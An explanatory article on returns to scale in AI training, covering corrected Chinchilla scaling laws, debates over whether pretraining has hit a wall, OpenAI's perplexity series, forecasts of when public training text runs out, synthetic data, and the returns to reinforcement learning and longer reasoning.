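Chinchilla, the test of the new recipe, used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. For two years, developers had been getting less from their compute than they could have, although they had not reached any limit on scaling. Disappointing results from a large run can therefore come from a flawed recipe.

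Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run after release. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now deliberately train small models on far more data than this. These models have a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved, so comparing the sizes of commercial models is not a reliable test of the scaling law.

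### What ten times the compute buys

Training compute is about 6ND, so for a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split is the point at which shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. If a developer keeps to this split, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

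Hoffmann's exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. When compute is split optimally between the two, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Hoffmann's constants were slightly wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart by measuring each dot's position and colour, then refitted the formula. The published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's other methods pointed to about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The published margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 training runs. One cause was rounding b from 0.2849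 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at a typical 100 billion tokens. The other cause, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the fitting software stopped before it found the best values.

The corrected fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal, and found almost the same rate of return.

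| Fit | a | b | Reducible loss removed by 10x compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | 91x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% | 49x |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 33% | 51x |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute only to the extent that the exponents a and b differ. Because they are nearly equal, roughly the same ratio is right for small and large runs.

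The correction makes the returns better but the floor higher. With the new constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and only 0.157 of that is reducible. If a developer scaled Chinchilla up in the best proportions, the formula gives:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.157 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| 10x | 0.104 | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| 100x | 0.069 | 1.89 | 6.6 |
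| 1,000x | 0.046 | 1.86 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.82 | 6.2 |

The lower rows are far outside the range of Hoffmann's data. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the 1,000x row is about 6 × 10²⁶, or 200,000 times the largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets (3 × 10²¹). *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann's data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to smaller runs, its forecasts for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew. The floor, E, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

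### Toby Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these laws describe remarkably slow progress. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he points out that this is hard to see in the well-known charts because their axes have been stretched so that the line runs from one corner to the other. In Kaplan's chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 gives about the same figure, since halving the loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.050), which is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. Ord calls these "extreme diminishing returns". The paradox is that AI improved very visibly during the same years, and that developers took these laws as a reason to invest.

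Ord told 80,000 Hours that each time the field wants to halve the remaining error, it needs a million times more compute. The field has managed this once, and he thinks it would probably be "game over" after a second halving.

Ord's figure of a million comes from Kaplan's formula, which assumes that training can remove all of the loss. The later formula includes a term, E, for the loss that training can't remove. Under that formula, halving the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute, far less than Ord's figure. But no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because E is more than 90% of it.

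Even so, a 50-fold increase in compute is large. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, developers need about two years and five months to halve the reducible loss without better algorithms. If spending stopped growing and their only gain was 49% more computation per dollar each year, they would need almost ten years. Ord is therefore right that progress through pretraining depends on inputs growing at a rate that few industries have sustained.

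A small percentage change in loss can go with a large change in what a model knows, so a slow fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, a difference of little more than 1%. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which was over seven percentage points better than Gopher. The models differed in a few minor ways besides size and data, so the lower loss may not explain the whole gain.

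### How small gains can lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a more general reply. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H. The number of steps that the model can complete with probability s is therefore:

H = ln s/ln p

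For a 50% chance of success, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

Each gain in per-step accuracy is a tenth of the one before, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. A benchmark of short questions would show a plateau near 100% even as the model became able to complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues point out that ever smaller gains in per-step accuracy could produce the exponential growth in time horizons that METR reports.

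The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave in practice with a deliberately easy task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. At each turn they gave it one word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

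Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but they soon made mistakes. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time. Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones, even though they had little advantage on the first step. This supports the idea that scale improves reliability in a way that a single-step test would miss.

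The errors were not independent, however. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers. Even with a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as they added mistakes. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, even in larger models, though not in models that reason at length before answering. This effect makes tasks fail sooner than the formula predicts, but a model that can detect and correct its mistakes can go on for longer.

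METR's results also suggest that real tasks do not fit the simple formula. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, a model's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon (ln 0.5/ln 0.8). In METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, it was nearly 11 times as long. A likely reason is that some tasks include a step that the model can't do at all, so it will fail those tasks however reliable it becomes at everything else.

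The formula also leaves out how much compute better accuracy requires. At high accuracy, doubling the length of a task requires halving the error rate per step. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss. Each doubling would then require about 50 times as much effective compute, which would take about 19 months if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example where every input keeps growing. The time horizons METR measures have doubled every four to seven months. Either errors on real steps fall much faster than the loss, or most of the growth has come from something other than pretraining.

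At least some of the progress on long tasks has come from sources other than larger pretraining runs. On the addition task used by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without writing out intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed over 2,100. The difference between the two DeepSeek models owes little to pretraining, so the base model's loss is a poor guide to how long a task the finished product can complete. Sinha and colleagues show that diminishing returns per step are compatible with rapid progress, but not that larger pretraining runs are the cheapest way to achieve it.

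### November 2024 and GPT-4.5

The claim that AI had "hit a wall" became common in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that researchers were again looking for the next big idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall. In December, Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the supply of text was not growing.

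OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. It was better than its predecessors at conversation and at recalling facts, but it trailed OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science. It was very expensive to run, and OpenAI soon announced plans to stop offering the model to developers.

The scaling law predicts a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a rule of thumb that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number meant about ten times the pretraining compute. By that rule, GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. The corrected exponents imply that the hundredfold increase removed about 56% of the reducible loss and the tenfold increase removed about 34% of what was left. GPT-4.5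 could therefore have been exactly on trend and still have disappointed people who expected as large an improvement as GPT-4 had been.

The reports could still be right. Sutskever and the companies knew their own results, and a run can follow the trend and still be a bad investment. By then OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply by training them to reason.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people treated it as the next test of scaling. Because of its name, they expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When its gains over OpenAI's existing reasoning models were moderate, commentators again concluded that scaling had stopped working.

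But GPT-5 was probably not a larger run. Before the release, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* predicted that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with further training on top. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought OpenAI could improve its models more by spending on post-training, and could do this sooner with a smaller base model. If GPT-5 did use less compute, its results don't show that a larger run would have failed.

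A company with a strong interest in building the best model decided that a very large pretraining run was not the best use of additional compute, which is some evidence about relative returns. Supporters of the wall thesis can fairly count that in their favour. However, overall progress did not slow. GPT-5's time horizon was more than four times that of o1, released eight months earlier.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

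Outsiders had little direct evidence about pretraining until OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charted the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates the essay to 22 November 2026. Pachocki published it to propose loss as a shared measure for limits on AI development, but its chart is also the best public record of whether pretraining is still improving.

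Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the losses are well below those in Hoffmann's experiments and are not comparable with them. Pachocki gives OpenAI's losses as "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

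| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and loss fell very sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called GPT-5.5 "a new base" in April 2026, as quoted in *GPT 6*.

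If this reading is correct, people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were right, at least about OpenAI. The models its customers used in late 2025 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4, and most of their advantage came from later training and from reasoning. However, GPT-4.5 showed that a larger run still lowered the loss, and the models of 2026 lowered it much further, so pretraining had not hit a wall. The stall also did not cause a plateau, because time horizons and benchmark scores kept rising throughout.

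#### Is the pattern real?

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss of 910/950, or 0.96 per token. A better model could therefore show no improvement on the chart. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem.

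Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this, but reports that OpenAI acknowledges the amount of held-out data is small. The sharp improvement in 2026 has some outside support. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This suggests that at least one other developer has moved well beyond GPT-4's level, although a single result doesn't show how quickly Microsoft got there.

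#### Larger runs or better methods?

OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It did not publish the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the loss fell for each tenfold increase in compute, or how much of the fall came from better algorithms. The series is strong evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weak evidence about the returns to size alone, and it is compatible with the steep costs in Ord's argument.

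The unknown floor makes the required compute even harder to estimate. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI does not know how unpredictable its test code is. The table below shows the increase in effective compute a developer would need to go from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, and then to 0.69, the middle of the range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities". The estimates use Besiroglu's exponents, which may not hold for code, and a range of assumed values for the floor.

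| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5x | 2.5x |
| 0.5 | 13x | 6x |
| 0.6 | 41x | 25x |

The next step is easy if the floor is low, but with a floor of 0.6 it would take about 15 months even if effective compute grew twelvefold a year.

#### Does lower loss cause new abilities?

Pachocki believes a model's loss largely determines what it can be trained to do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning, which later became the basis for reasoning models. At losses below 0.8, OpenAI saw major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. It had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, important results began to come in quick succession.

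These observations were made afterwards. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the series can't yet be used to predict what a model will be able to do at 0.69. As thezvi notes, almost everything about AI models has been improving at once, and a correlation between loss and mathematical ability doesn't show that the first caused the second. Loss also misses a great deal. Reasoning at length greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove accuracy.

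Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, but he thinks each small reduction will then bring a larger leap in intelligence. This is close to Sinha's argument, and it may well be true. It also means that a flattening loss curve would not show whether AI had reached a plateau. That would require looking at what the models could do.

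## Whether training data will run out

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers scale parameters and data in proportion, they will need about 2.2 (the square root of five) times as many tokens each year. The amount of text on the web probably grows by less than 10% a year, so training runs will outgrow public human text, most likely between 2028 and the early 2030s. Developers can probably gain a few more years by repeating text and training on it more carefully. After that they would depend on other kinds of data, mainly text written by models, and nobody has shown publicly how much progress that data can support.

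### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They began with the number of pages in Google's index. They took 100 words, measured how often each appears in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. That was also their median answer (95% interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). The rest is multiplication:

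250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Every number here is uncertain, so the estimate comes from simulating many combinations of values. The median is 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to be useful, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could keep between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the researchers treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. With middle values for both adjustments, the stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same study, gives 300 trillion (90% interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion).

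This "effective" stock counts the same text about four times. The distinct text worth training on is only about 100 trillion tokens.

### The forecast from 2024

To estimate how fast developers use text, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Dataset sizes had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest were around 10 trillion tokens. One of their projections continues this trend. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so dataset growth slows when compute growth does. Combining the two, they expected a single training run to use the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

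The interval is fairly narrow, given how uncertain the stock is, because exponential growth uses up even a large stock quickly. At 2.4-fold growth a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by less than ten months, and increasing it tenfold delays exhaustion by about two years and seven months.

An earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Epoch AI attributes the later date to two findings. The first, that carefully filtered web pages are as useful as books and scientific papers, raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The second, that repeating text during training does little harm, raised it another two- to fivefold. The estimate grew because researchers learned to use more of the existing text, and they may do so again.

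### How many tokens a run needs

Pretraining compute C is about six FLOP per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model that trains on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so C = 6D²/20. Rearranging gives:

D = √(20C/6)

The largest runs have probably passed about 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Share of a 400-trillion-token stock |
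|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 5% |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 14% |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 46% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 408 trillion | 102% |

At fivefold growth a year, a developer would go from the first row to the last in just under four years.

However, most developers train smaller models on more tokens than the formula recommends. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives under 6 trillion tokens for that much compute. If larger runs kept DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters, they would use 400 trillion tokens at about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 1/35 of the compute in the last row. The comparison is rough because the 20-token rule comes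 from models that use every parameter for every token. As text became scarce, developers could also lower the ratio and accept models that cost more to run.

### Datasets in 2025 and 2026

If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. The datasets whose sizes have been published are smaller. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model trained on 17 trillion. Two models from August 2026 used less. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, though the Motif figure would be over 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. The largest of these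 datasets is DeepSeek's, at 33 trillion, which is growth of only 1.5-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion about two years earlier.

If that rate continued, a run would use 400 trillion tokens in about 2032. If growth returned to 2.4-fold, it would happen in 2029.

This is weak evidence that the forecast was too early, because the companies with the largest budgets mostly keep their dataset sizes secret, which is why Villalobos and colleagues could not include GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. Token counts also no longer measure how much human-written text a model was trained on. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, and the A.X K2 dataset also includes synthetic text. Slower growth in the published figures could mean either that good text is already getting scarce or that developers prefer to use their compute for later stages of training.

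### Repeating text

The standard result on repeating training data comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the result as showing that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. The benefit of further passes fades quickly. Muennighoff's scaling law implies that repetition can increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of at most 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues capped this factor at five because reaching the higher figure would take a very large and inefficient number of passes.

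Developers already routinely repeat training data. The appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source of text with its size and the planned number of passes over it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that too many passes over the same text make a model *overfit*, which means that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. They point out that Muennighoff's team, whose law assumes that more passes never hurt, knew about overfitting and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for overfitting to the scaling law. Under their version, extra compute is better spent on a larger model once repetition stops helping. Earlier work had mostly favoured more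 passes over more parameters, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026).

Enlarging a model without adding data also helps only up to a point, because a larger model cannot remove the loss that comes from limited data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging the model alone can match up to a hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling, but that getting most of this gain takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute. They think this approach could sustain progress at a falling rate for three to six years before a final plateau.

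### Pretraining with more compute than text

These calculations assume that developers keep training in the usual way. Kim and colleagues asked which training method would work best if the amount of text were fixed and compute were unlimited. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, loss eventually rose as they added passes over the data or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

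They then used much stronger *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it loss fell steadily as models grew. They also used *ensembling*, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions.

| Method | Best loss from 200 million tokens | Data that the standard method would need to match it |
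|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned repetition | 3.75 | 1x |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3x |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2x |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models and ensembles. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times the data. Running several models for every answer would be expensive, but one small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

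The standard method already includes repetition, so these gains would come on top of the allowance for repeated text already counted in the stock. In a compute-optimal run, 5.2 times the data supports about 27 times the compute, or about two years of growth at the recent rate.

The main doubt is whether the method works at larger scale. Kim and colleagues tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's is about 20,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the advantage persists with more data, but they describe the curves as noisy. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) found that the gains grow with compute when developers adjust the training settings for each size of model. It also found that keeping the settings fixed, as Lovelace and colleagues had done, leads to recommendations that get worse with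 more compute. Its main comparison used 100 million tokens of distinct text, so it supports the method but doesn't settle whether it works for frontier models.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers one way to compare these methods, by converting each repeated or otherwise derived token into an equivalent amount of fresh text. A developer could use this conversion to tell whether compute, data or model size is the main limit on a training run. The conversion also implies that there is no single date when data runs out, because the value of the remaining text depends on how developers use it.

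### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video at 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as about 30 tokens of text. These numbers are very rough. Their stated inputs for video (a trillion seconds uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, and YouTube hosting 7% of all video) give about 4,300 trillion. But if the useful information in a video is mostly speech, a second is worth at most four or five tokens. Even with the higher video figure, images and video would increase the unfiltered stock only about tenfold, delaying exhaustion by less than three years at 2.4-fold annual growth.

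It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from pictures. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) claims that training on text and images together from an early stage improves a model's ability with both. The report is a developer's account of its own model, and it gives no estimate of how much text an image can replace.

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and the messaging apps each contain on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Using all of it would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The text also belongs to several competing companies, so no single developer is likely to get all of it.

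Licensing is easier, and AI companies have paid publishers and websites for access to their text, but licensed collections are small. By the same estimate, everything people had posted on Reddit came to about 0.6 trillion tokens, less than 2% of what DeepSeek used. Such deals can improve a dataset's quality or reduce legal risk, but they add little to its size. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

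### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The question is whether a model can learn anything useful from this text.

The best-known reason for doubt is *model collapse*. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. To see how this can happen, suppose a fact appears once in 1,000 documents, and a model writes 1,000 new documents in which every fact has the same probability as before. The chance that this fact appears in none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model. After five generations, about 73% of such facts would have disappeared.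 Common facts would survive, so the text would become steadily less varied.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this depends on discarding the original text. If developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it, they avoid most of the damage. In the example, the document with the rare fact stays in every training set, so every generation can learn it. Developers have no reason to delete their human text, so the worst version of collapse is unlikely. But avoiding damage doesn't necessarily improve a model, and Kim and colleagues note that Gerstgrasser's comparisons did not hold compute or data equal.

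Kim's own experiment is better evidence of a benefit. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a clearly lower loss than the best model of that size from ordinary pretraining. The first model had no information that wasn't in the original text, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the second model in effect averages its own way of learning with that of the first, as an ensemble would. If so, synthetic text helps a model learn more from what people have already written, and the gains should eventually run out.

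Developers now use synthetic text on a large scale. DatologyAI's synthetic data for Trinity Large included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages. The rewriting turned articles into questions and answers, for example, or made their style more like a textbook's. Sirovatka and colleagues report strong benchmark results but credit the data preparation as a whole, so the contribution of the rewritten text is unknown. DeepSeek removes mass-produced machine text from its web data, citing the risk of collapse. The two practices are consistent, since a developer can choose and check the text it generates but has little control over what others post online.

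The case for synthetic data is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers. The check adds information that the model's output did not contain. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the limit, but were unsure whether its success in these fields would carry over to ordinary language, where checking is harder. O'Brien, in *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that training mainly on a quadrillion tokens of synthetic text "seems inefficient."

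## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

From late 2024, developers had two new ways to turn compute into better answers: running reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable tasks and letting the trained model reason for longer before it answered. These methods kept AI improving while OpenAI's base models were barely getting better at predicting text. Their returns look broadly like those of pretraining, in that multiplying compute by a given factor brings a roughly constant gain until performance levels off. RL at first seemed to need much less compute for each gain because developers had started from so little, but this phase is probably over. Longer reasoning still helps, but it uses extra compute on every question.

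### How a model learns from its own attempts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up. A model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program checks the final answers. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

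Reinforcement learning (RL) looked like an answer to the limits of pretraining because nobody has to write the reasoning the model learns from. Morris's *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* argued that developers were approaching the end of web text and that RL could let a model create new lines of reasoning on its own. Morris also saw practical obstacles. Training runs lasted only a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and checking an answer could mean compiling and testing a program.

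When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute used for RL in one chart and with the compute used for reasoning in the other. RL budgets were small at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

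### The ceiling on a training run

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early part, as scaling laws allow for pretraining. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total and found that this formula described their runs well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts at held-out problems that the model gets right after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. At that value, doubling compute from the midpoint raises the model from 50% to 80% of its total gain, and doubling it again brings it to 94%, leaving only 6% for all further compute to add.

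In the largest test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted a curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000. The later results fell close to the curve. In a comparison of training recipes, ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, but even with unlimited further training on the same data, the model should not get much more than 61% of attempts right.

That would be a wall for one training run, but not for RL in general, because Khatri and colleagues could move the ceiling:

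- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment.
- Allowing outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.
- A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

Several popular adjustments changed only how quickly a run approached its ceiling. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, undoing any one of them also made little difference to the ceiling. The easy corrections to a training recipe may therefore run out, leaving larger models, longer reasoning and new problems as the main ways to raise the ceiling.

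The ceiling is less certain than the close fit suggests. The test extrapolated only to twice the compute, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance, fits about as well over the observable range. On average, both formulas explain over 99% of the variation. Both also predict well up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less well in coding and planning. According to the same paper, the plateau usually appears only in a late stage that most training runs lack the compute to reach. METR's time horizons present the same difficulty, because early data gave little indication of where a curve would level off. The formula without a ceiling must eventually fail, since a model cannot get more than 100% of attempts right, but it could hold well beyond 61%.

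### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that RL mostly makes a model more likely to find answers it could already find. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. RL seemed to have made the models favor their most reliable approaches and lose some rarer ones that occasionally worked.

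A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If RL raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but by Yue's standard it has not learned to solve anything new. The training method makes this result plausible. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only 0.16% of the time, so RL almost never has a correct answer to reinforce.

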